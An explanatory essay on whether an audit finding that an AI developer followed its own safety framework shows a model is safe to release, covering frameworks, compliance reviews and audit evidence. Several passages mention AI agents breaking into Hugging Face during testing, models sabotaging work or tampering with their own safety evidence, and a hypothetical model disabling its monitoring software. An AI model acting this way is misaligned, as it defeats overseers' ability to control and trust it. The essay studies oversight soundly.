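# Does compliance with its own safety framework show that an AI developer's model is safe to release?

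## Safety frameworks, audits and release decisions

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer lists the catastrophic risks it will test its models for and the safeguards it will use against them. The risks are ones such as mass casualties from a weapon built with a model's help, a major cyberattack or loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each have a framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) put the number of companies with one at twelve in May 2025, and described the main purpose of frameworks as keeping such risks to an acceptable level.

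Developers write their own safety frameworks, apply them and mostly assess their own compliance, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company does what it promised. An independent audit is one remedy. Suppose an auditor reports that a company followed every step of its framework for a new model, running the tests on schedule, writing up the results and getting the right signatures. A government department considering buying access to the model asks whether the report shows that the model is safe.

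A model is safe to release if its residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, is acceptable by some stated standard for that model, in the form being released and with its intended users. The department wants to know about this risk, but the auditor's report does not cover it, and the auditor may never have looked into it. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to commissioning a third-party review of its own conduct about once a year, but limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

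A developer that keeps its promises is probably more trustworthy than one that breaks them, so the audit is somewhat useful to the department. How useful depends on what the framework requires and how much it leaves to the judgement of the people who run it.

### What a framework contains

Anthropic (2026) dates its first framework to September 2023. OpenAI published its own that December (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments and companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies across the industry promised to adopt such frameworks. Some laws now require them.

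*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. It finds that the frameworks share a set of elements: a list of critical risks, thresholds for each, methods of evaluation, rules for deployment and safeguards, and some arrangement for who decides. Most central are the capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but risk is harder to estimate because it also depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely someone is to cause it. Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers often don't explain how they infer risk from test results.

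Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic promises to maintain protections for these models that are at least as strong as its present ones. These include classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material), access controls, bounties for people who find ways around the defences, and measures against theft of the model.

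Alongside this promise, Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit unilaterally to the industry recommendations as a whole. An auditor can therefore hold the company to its list of protections but not to the recommendation, which is much closer to what the department is asking about.

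The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

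Compliance depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI wrote a report on its safeguards and that the right people read it, but deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient means answering the same question the department asked.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. Ziosi and colleagues count it among the most established frameworks, and they note that Anthropic assigns responsibility to a named officer, while Google relies on a group, its AGI Safety Council.

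Developers' safety frameworks change, sometimes quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, five of them in 2026. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on the approval of senior people and on risk reports, in which it argues publicly that the risks of its models are justified. Compliance therefore means something rather different now from what it meant in 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its framework. In that breach, in July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

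A company may also have more than one framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company warns that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Before relying on an audit, the department should find out which document and version the auditor used.

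### From training to release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes (closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach) with no live internet access. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses first. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, while external deployment is what most people mean by release.

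Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results determine which thresholds apply. In Anthropic's catastrophic-risk evaluations, specialists examine both what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users or sabotages its work. If these evaluations miss an ability, the company may correctly follow the rules for a less dangerous model than the one it has.

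Internal use can start well before the public hears of a model. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, the people exposed to the model were mostly company staff, but there was still some risk. A model used inside an AI developer might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's policy explicitly covers this danger. Version 3.4 requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose such risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

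At these early stages, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, approves the relevant development and deployment decisions. OpenAI's account is vaguer. It states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so an auditor would want to know when review and oversight are required.

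Then the developer tests the safeguards by paying people to try to defeat them. OpenAI writes up the results in a Safeguards Report, alongside a report on the model's capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", as OpenAI put it when it introduced the current version of its framework. Leadership makes the decision. The group therefore makes the judgement that the government department wants, but an auditor who checks procedure can establish only that the group made it using the required reports.

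Anthropic ties its main safety document less closely to any one release. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskier internal ones. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

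The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. When Anthropic releases a model between two reports, it publishes a system card describing the model and its tests. If it determines that the model is significantly more capable than anything it has analysed before, it must also publish a new risk analysis.

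Developers also sometimes withhold a model that their framework would allow them to release. Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release, and wrote in the model's system card that this choice did not stem from its policy's requirements. OpenAI likewise describes holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### What an outsider can examine

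An outsider can examine the safety framework itself, the company's conduct, the model with its safeguards, or the company's argument about risk. Reports of an "audit" do not always make clear which of these the auditor examined.

The document is the easiest to examine, since anyone can read a published framework and ask whether a company that followed it exactly would keep risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues did a version of this by comparing frameworks with standards from older industries. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this work is part of an adequacy review, which also covers how the company implements the framework. They distinguish it from a compliance review, which checks only whether the company did what its framework prescribes.

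A compliance review examines the developer's conduct, so the reviewer needs records and interviews. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in October 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations. These techniques draw out a model's best performance, for example by letting it reason step by step or by keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all the lapses it found posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. But a reviewer who simply counts breaches would give these two equal weight, even though a buyer can learn almost nothing about the model from a three-day delay, while weak elicitation can make a dangerous ability look smaller than it is.

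Whether a developer has followed its own safety framework can depend on how the framework is interpreted. An online essay, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, alleges that Anthropic missed a deadline in its own policy. Whether it did depends on when Claude Mythos Preview counts as publicly deployed, because the duty to publish starts then. Giving outsiders closer access might settle such disputes sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, reports that the company has begun to work with embedded outside evaluators, and he proposes giving such evaluators access much like an employee's.

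Someone who examines the model itself has to specify its safeguards and who will use it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. The residual risk may differ between the two, so an evaluator could not assume that a finding about Fable 5 would hold for Mythos 5 if the general public could use it. Someone reviewing Anthropic's conduct, however, might reach the same verdict for both.

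Finally, a reviewer can assess whether the evidence supports the company's argument about risk, which may appear in a risk report or in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from what METR published, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a model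 can do while still posing little risk, at least for the moment.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models". Yet in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns a single model. An auditor of conduct could check whether Anthropic followed its policy in reaching each finding. To judge whether either finding is correct, the auditor would have to work through the evidence, as METR did.

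## What a compliance audit checks and what its verdict means

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, however strict or lax, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework itself meets a standard of acceptable risk. Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on running a compliance review, so they wrote their own and left adequacy to a separate paper.

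*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a kind of adequacy review. It grades the frameworks of twelve companies and gives seven of them 0% for the involvement of internal auditors. A company with that score could still be following its own framework fully, because the framework may not require internal auditors.

Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" to "audit". In their usage, an audit typically tests compliance with a law, follows a more formal process and gives a higher level of assurance. Others use the terms less carefully, so a buyer who receives an "audit" of a voluntary framework should find out how formal it was.

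### What the reviewer can look at

The evidence comes in four kinds. Structural information concerns how the company means to govern itself, and comes from organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers and anything the company has published. Procedural information concerns how the company puts those intentions into practice, and comes from internal documents such as process descriptions, incident reports and approval emails. The reviewer gathers operational information by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings, or following one task from start to finish. Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

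Suppose the framework requires a safety officer to approve every deployment. The organisation chart shows that the company has one, and an email shows that she approved this deployment. An interview might reveal that she had twenty minutes to read two hundred pages, and the system log might show that the model went live an hour before she sent the email.

A pass therefore means little until the reader knows what the reviewer saw. Homewood and colleagues concede that structural information alone gives only limited assurance of actual compliance, yet their cheapest option, the "minimalist" one, uses nothing else. Their "more ambitious" option adds procedural documents and staff interviews, and only the "comprehensive" one uses all four kinds of information. Companies have a reason to withhold information, since a reviewer can leak or lose it. One study the paper cites counted 247 security incidents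 caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Secure reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens would reduce the risk.

Even with full technical access, a compliance reviewer tests the model mainly to confirm that the safeguards her client promised are in place. She may well learn a good deal about risk, but she doesn't need to report it to answer the compliance question.

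### Three ways to grade a company

The simplest method is to grade each commitment in the framework as written, either pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. This takes few resources, and outsiders can match each grade to a sentence in the framework. But two reviewers may interpret the same sentence differently.

The company can instead translate its framework into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify risk. It writes down what must be true for each commitment to hold, then lists the controls that should make it true. A reviewer tests a random selection of them. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is for a safety case to remain accurate after the model's deployment, and the controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after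 each release. The reviewer marks each control yes or no. A company could get a yes for every control and still have an out-of-date safety case, since people can hold a meeting and miss the problem.

The last method grades processes on a five-level scale of maturity, from "reactive" to "optimized". For a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds, a company at level 1 does little or no forecasting. A company at level 3 has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. Companies often aim for level 3, and a company that reaches its target counts as compliant. The scale requires tracking the accuracy of forecasts only from level 4, so a company aiming for level 3 could comply even if its forecasts had been inaccurate for years.

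Homewood and colleagues think maturity scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs. They suggest controls for any company willing to do more than the minimum.

### One clause worked through

An imaginary developer's framework might promise, "We will evaluate each model before deployment and apply sufficient safeguards if it reaches the threshold." OpenAI's rule for models at its High level is much like this. The promise doesn't specify which evaluations count, who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, or what would make a safeguard sufficient. An auditor might agree with the company on five controls.

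| Control | Evidence | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before testing starts, the head of evaluations approves a written list of tests for the threshold. | The dated list and the approval email | Procedural |
| 2. Staff complete every test on the list before deployment, using the version of the model that the company will deploy. | Test results, and system logs showing dates and model versions | Technical |
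| 3. A named officer compares the results with the threshold and records, with reasons, whether the model has reached it. | The written record, and an interview with the officer | Procedural |
| 4. If it has, engineers switch on every safeguard in the company's plan before any outside user gets access. | System logs, and the auditor's own attempts to trigger the safeguards | Technical |
| 5. A red team (people who attack the safeguards in order to test them) reports to a safety committee, which decides before deployment whether the safeguards are sufficient. | The red team's report, the committee's minutes, and interviews with the red team | Procedural, structural and operational |

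Now suppose the company tests a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the model reaches the threshold. Engineers switch on the classifiers. The red team attacks them for two weeks and finds three tricks that get past them, and the engineers manage to block two. The committee reads the report, notes that the remaining trick takes an expert several days, and records in its minutes that it considers the safeguards sufficient. The company releases the model the next morning.

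All five controls pass. The auditor could sign this:

> We checked this model's release against five controls derived from the company's safety framework. In our opinion, the company carried out all five. We offer no opinion on whether the tests could reveal every relevant ability of the model or whether the safeguards are sufficient.

A careful auditor would insist on the last sentence, and a press release would probably drop it.

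The government department thinking of buying access does learn something from this. The company ran its tests, it didn't launch with the classifiers switched off, and somebody tried to break them first. The department would still have to find out:

- whether a determined user could get more out of the model than the testers did;
- how many more tricks a longer attack on the safeguards would have found;
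- whether the unblocked trick will stay slow and difficult once people start sharing it;
- how much harm someone who got past the classifiers could do, and how likely anyone is to try;
- whether the model is dangerous in some way that the framework doesn't mention;
- whether the answers will change when the company updates the model or connects it to new tools.

The auditor knows about the unblocked trick from the red team's report, but the department may not know about it if it receives only the signed opinion.

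### The word "sufficient"

The fifth control checks what a committee did instead of checking the safeguards themselves, so it would pass even if the committee had misunderstood the report or been anxious to meet a launch date.

To judge the safeguards herself, the auditor would have to estimate how many people could use the unblocked trick and what they might achieve with it, then decide how much of that risk is tolerable. She would be redoing the committee's work, and assessing adequacy rather than compliance. She might also lack the expertise. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and organisations that evaluate AI models the other way round. They suggest hiring one of each.

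The company could also define "sufficient" in advance. It might promise not to deploy until a red team has spent 500 hours without finding any single trick that gets most of a fixed list of forbidden questions past the classifiers. An auditor can count the hours and check the answers, and the committee would have much less room to rationalize a weakness. But the company chose 500 hours, and counting them doesn't show whether that is too few or more than necessary.

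Anthropic has moved away from this kind of precision. In its current policy, it calls specific lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the sort of argument a developer should make about risk. Anthropic has a decent case, since a list from 2024 may fit the models of 2026 badly, but the change leaves a compliance reviewer with less to check on the points that matter most to a buyer.

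### How a verdict can be wrong

An auditor will sometimes get the facts wrong. A false pass, in which she finds a company compliant when it isn't, is more dangerous than a false fail because it reassures people who ought to worry.

Sampling alone can produce a false pass. If a company neglects five of its 100 controls and a reviewer tests ten at random, she has about a 58% chance of missing all five. Incentives can too, because reviewers want to keep their clients. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them with the agencies that gave top ratings to bad packages of loans before the 2008 crash. Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, having them say where it falls short, using more than one reviewer where expertise is limited, and avoiding firms that sell the company other services.

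An audit that wrongly finds a breach unfairly damages the company's reputation. Ambiguous rules make disputes over verdicts likely. One example is a lapse that Anthropic reported in October 2024. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with tasks that it considered a stronger assessment, but on one reading of its policy, it should also have amended the policy. Given the same facts, a strict reviewer would have recorded a breach and a lenient one an improvement.

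Some commitments can't be measured, including some that look precise. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, a margin of further scaling between a model and a dangerous ability. In the same self-review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and the new policy dropped the number. A reviewer can report only that she cannot tell whether the company complied with such a clause.

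Homewood and colleagues propose rewriting commitments as if-then rules so that they are easier to measure. Anthropic's policy at the time stated that the company "may" ask outside experts for input before making final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked. A reviewer could test compliance with a rule that named the circumstances in which Anthropic must consult experts. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers finish by listing the commitments that need a sharper definition, so that the next year's review is less of a formality.

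What staff know may be the hardest evidence to get. Employees may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Some stand to gain financially from a launch. Others worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or about creating a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing, which a court could treat as negligence. Homewood and colleagues suggest remedies including anonymous reporting, private interviews, whistleblower protection and a plain explanation of what staff may tell a reviewer. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, though a bonus that depends on a clean report might give staff another reason to keep quiet.

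Anthropic has adopted some of these measures. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and its board receives quarterly updates on the reports. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, welcomed the publication of the system's rules in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), but wanted the company to also publish how often people use the system and what happens to them afterwards. People who report internally can face retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the US financial regulator in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally.

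Outsiders' access to staff is in dispute at OpenAI, which in November 2026 let researchers from four organisations begin work inside the company. They aren't reviewing compliance, but a compliance reviewer on the same terms would struggle to collect operational evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches one of the four, Apollo Research, without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo's summary of its terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI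 refused to confirm something.

### Why have one at all

Despite these problems, Homewood and colleagues think third-party compliance reviews are worth having. They expect companies to follow their frameworks more closely when they anticipate a review, and cite research from 2005 in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit. Staff also sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior management. The research they draw on comes from other settings, so the size of the effect at an AI developer is unknown, but an effect in the same direction seems plausible.

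Boards and employees on other projects benefit from an audit because they otherwise depend on the people who run the framework to report on how well they run it. Among outsiders, the paper mentions governments, customers and competitors. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released, so evidence that a rival keeps its promises is useful to them. It might also make them less inclined to rush out untested models.

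Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper, founded an institute called AVERI to campaign for independent audits of leading AI models. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that large businesses might require audits before they buy, and that insurers might require them before they provide cover.

A buyer would benefit most from a review tied to the release of the model it wants. Homewood and colleagues consider this option and note that companies would probably resist it, since a bad finding could delay a launch. Even their comprehensive package includes only one review every twelve months, with a public summary. An annual review may end before the company has finished training the model, in which case the buyer learns about the company's earlier habits but not whether they continued.

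### Reviews carried out by late 2026

As of late November 2026, no developer appears to have published a third-party review of its compliance with its own safety framework. Two companies had promised to commission such reviews by the time Homewood and colleagues wrote.

Anthropic's promise of a review remained in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. The review is to cover the policy's "main procedural commitments", a phrase that Anthropic doesn't define. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly as two examples of procedural commitments in the original policy. An auditor could confirm both without examining a model. The policy also makes that officer responsible for judgement calls on what the policy means, so if an auditor disagrees with Anthropic about a clause, Anthropic's own officer may already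 have decided how to interpret it.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy, which runs to 26 May 2026, mentions no third-party compliance review. Anthropic's commitment to commission one roughly every year was in force in 2025, so one should have taken place by now. It may have gone unpublished, since Anthropic did not promise to publish it. AIWI mentions an "RSP review with METR", in which Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its whistleblowing system, but doesn't say what the review covered or found. The October 2024 list of lapses, which Anthropic compiled itself, is therefore the closest thing to published compliance findings.

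The other company is G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. In February 2025 it announced annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", alongside internal governance audits. G42 also promises annual transparency reports in its framework. It is unclear whether G42 has carried out any external review or still intends to.

Outsiders have instead published mostly about risk. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report that covered AI systems that automate research. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low, but evidence that emerged later persuaded it to accept that conclusion. A compliance reviewer could still have passed the original report.

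OpenAI's new assessors are also looking at models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. None of these tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework*. A buyer worried about a particular model might well prefer these tasks to a compliance check, but a company could in principle do well on all four assessments while breaking its own rules about who approves a release.

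## The argument from compliance to safety, premise by premise

An auditor finds that a developer complied with its safety framework, and a buyer concludes that the developer's new model is safe to release. The buyer has skipped several steps. In full, the argument is that the developer complied, so the model is safe to release, provided that:

1. the audit's finding is correct;
2. the framework covers the risks that matter for this model;
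3. the framework's thresholds and safeguards keep those risks acceptable;
4. the developer's evaluations measure what they claim to measure;
5. the framework's standard of acceptable risk is defensible;
6. nothing relevant changed between the audit and the release.

If all six premises are true, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But a compliance auditor collects evidence mainly for the first. The other five depend on what the framework contains, how well the tests work and what happens after the audit.

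### How each premise can fail on its own

A hypothetical company is about to sell public access to a model that helps scientists plan experiments. Its framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, an auditor has passed it, and the model is safe. In the variations that follow, one thing goes wrong at a time.

The auditor could be wrong that the developer complied. Suppose the framework tells staff to test the version they will release, but they test one from three weeks earlier, before a final round of training that made the model far better at planning work with viruses. The log lists both versions under the same name, and the auditor trusts it and records a pass. If staff had followed the framework, they would have found the dangerous capability.

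The auditor could also be right that the developer complied, while the framework leaves out the risk that matters. Suppose the model sometimes disables the software that monitors it on long tasks, because the monitoring slows it down, and customers are about to run thousands of copies with hardly any supervision. If the framework covers only risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, it wouldn't require staff to test for this behavior.

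A framework can also cover the right risk but set the threshold too high. Suppose the company must add classifiers once a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a dangerous virus. Its model covers every step except the last, which is in a textbook. Staff measure the model's ability accurately, find that it falls below the threshold and release it without classifiers.

Even if the threshold is sensible, the test may be a poor measure of what the model can do. For example, a model might do poorly on a written exam because the questions reward exact recall, yet be excellent at looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and explaining what went wrong, which is the help a malicious user would want. The model would then score below the threshold even though its actual capability is above it.

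The company's standard might be indefensible. For example, its framework might accept a one-in-fifty chance each year that somebody will use the model to kill more than a thousand people. If staff correctly put the chance at one in a hundred, the model comfortably meets the standard, but most of the people exposed to the risk would be appalled. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) described safety as a point of agreement between regulators, companies, experts and the community, and denied that it has any fixed standard. That may go too far, but a company can't make a risk acceptable by writing a number into its own framework, and an auditor can't make it acceptable by checking that number.

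Lastly, the system can change after the audit. Suppose the auditor finishes in March, but in May the company connects the model to a service that orders genetic material, and in June it releases the combined system. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an American expert committee's report on how to tell whether critical software deserves trust, states that "A modified system is a new system". Developers should re-examine their evidence after every modification, because a local change can alter how untouched parts behave. Software can also fail when only its surroundings change. Guidance software that worked in the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where their assumptions about its environment no longer held.

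The committee also points out that the argument can be no stronger than its weakest premise, and it has six. A buyer who is 90% sure of each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 53% sure that all six hold (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The premises probably aren't independent, because a company with careless testers may well have a careless framework too. Failures would then tend to occur together, and the chance that all six premises hold would be somewhat higher than 53%. A false premise removes this reason for thinking the model safe, but it doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

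### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Compliance and safety can occur in any combination. These four examples are invented.

| | Safe to release | Not safe to release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer complied | Staff run every required test on a small translation model, which turns out to know less about weapons than a public library does. | Staff correctly place a model below the threshold for classifiers, but it can teach a beginner everything about making a virus that the textbooks leave out. |
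| The developer did not comply | The safety officer approves the small translation model the day after its launch instead of the day before. | To meet a launch date, managers cancel the red team's attack on a powerful model's classifiers. Users get past them within a week and ask for help with a nerve agent. |

A developer can follow a lax framework and release a dangerous model, so compliance isn't sufficient for safety. It isn't necessary either, since a developer can break a rule without making a harmless model dangerous. Anthropic may well have done this in 2024, when it finished evaluations three days late. A company with no framework could also release a safe model, and many small companies presumably do.

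An audit could still be useful, because compliance can be evidence of safety without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as smoke can be evidence of fire. A buyer needs to know how often compliant and noncompliant developers produce safe and unsafe models, and in particular how often an unsafe model comes from a developer that passes the audit.

### How far a verdict should move a buyer

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 models, 80 are safe and 20 are not, so before seeing any audit, a buyer should give a model picked at random a 0.80 chance of being safe. An auditor then reviews each release, and a model "passes" if she finds that its developer complied. Safe models pass 95% of the time, since even careful developers sometimes make mistakes. The audit is weak if unsafe models pass 80% of the time and strong if they pass only 20% of the time.

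| | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is safe after a pass | Chance that a model is safe after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak audit | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 in 92, or about 0.83 | 4 in 8, or 0.50 |
| Strong audit | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 in 80, or 0.95 | 4 in 20, or 0.20 |

A pass from the weak audit raises the chance that the model is safe from 0.80 to about 0.83, so a buyer who hesitated before the audit should still hesitate. Before the audit, the odds that the model is safe are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate of safe models divided by the pass rate of unsafe ones. For the weak audit, that ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to 4.75 to 1. For the strong audit, it is 0.95 divided by 0.20, or 4.75, which raises them to 19 to 1.

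A failure on the weak audit is much more useful evidence than a pass, because it lowers the chance from 0.80 to 0.50, roughly ten times as far as a pass raises it. The government department could therefore reasonably refuse to buy after a failure without treating a pass as a reason to buy. But it would have to hear about the failure, and a company that commissions its own audit has little incentive to publish a failure.

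A pedantic auditor can also make the verdict uninformative. If she fails one safe model in five over late paperwork, safe models pass 80% of the time. If unsafe models also pass 80% of the time, the buyer learns nothing about a model's safety from either a pass or a fail.

### Why unsafe models pass

How many unsafe models pass the audit depends on both the auditor and the framework. Suppose that for 25 of 100 unsafe models, the developer broke a rule that would have caught the danger, perhaps by skipping a test or leaving a safeguard off. The auditor notices 20 of these breaches and misses 5. In the other 75 cases, the developer followed its framework, but the model is still dangerous because the framework omits the risk, sets the threshold too high or relies on a poor test. So 80 of the 100 unsafe models pass.

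A perfect auditor would notice all 25 breaches and pass the other 75 unsafe models. If the pass rate of safe models stayed at 95%, a pass from this auditor would raise the chance that a model is safe to 0.84 instead of 0.83. The pass rate of unsafe models would fall to 20% only if the framework were so strict that releasing at least 80 of the 100 unsafe models would break a rule, and the auditor noticed those breaches. With numbers similar to these, spending more on a thorough compliance audit adds very little evidence of safety until somebody improves the framework.

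Vague rules make the problem worse, because even an unsafe model can comply with a clause that any behaviour satisfies. The auditor's wish to keep her client also raises the pass rate, but Homewood and colleagues note that companies tend to seek out reputable auditors, which gives her a reason to protect her reputation. They don't estimate which pressure is stronger at AI companies.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for activities that give people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they reveal about real problems. An audit that unsafe systems pass easily has this flaw. Rae and Alexander observe that regulators usually assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would equally have revealed danger. For the audit, this means assuming that unsafe systems rarely pass.

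Probative blindness can occur even when people work hard on safety. Rae and Alexander cite research on NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that staff were quite willing to look for safety issues but very reluctant to believe that any of them was a real problem. Probative blindness is also not a permanent feature of a method, since one team may find a danger that another team misses using the same technique. Rae and Alexander's own evidence comes from four major accidents, which they picked because false beliefs about safety had played a large part, so they can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

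A buyer can check whether an audit shows safety or only compliance by asking what the auditor would have written if the model had been dangerous. In the imaginary audit with five controls, suppose any teenager could have used the unblocked trick to get past the classifiers in a minute. The auditor would have signed the same opinion as long as the committee still recorded that the safeguards were sufficient.

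### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Engineers have argued for decades about whether to judge a product by examining it or by examining how people made it. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford complain that software certifiers concentrate on how developers wrote the program. To certify a baby walker, by contrast, testers carry out precisely defined tests on it and measure the results. The paper argues that software certification should also focus on the product, with tests designed for the particular field and even the particular product.

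A compliance audit mostly shows whether an AI developer followed its own procedures. Judging the model itself requires the test results and an argument about what they mean for that model and the people who will use it.

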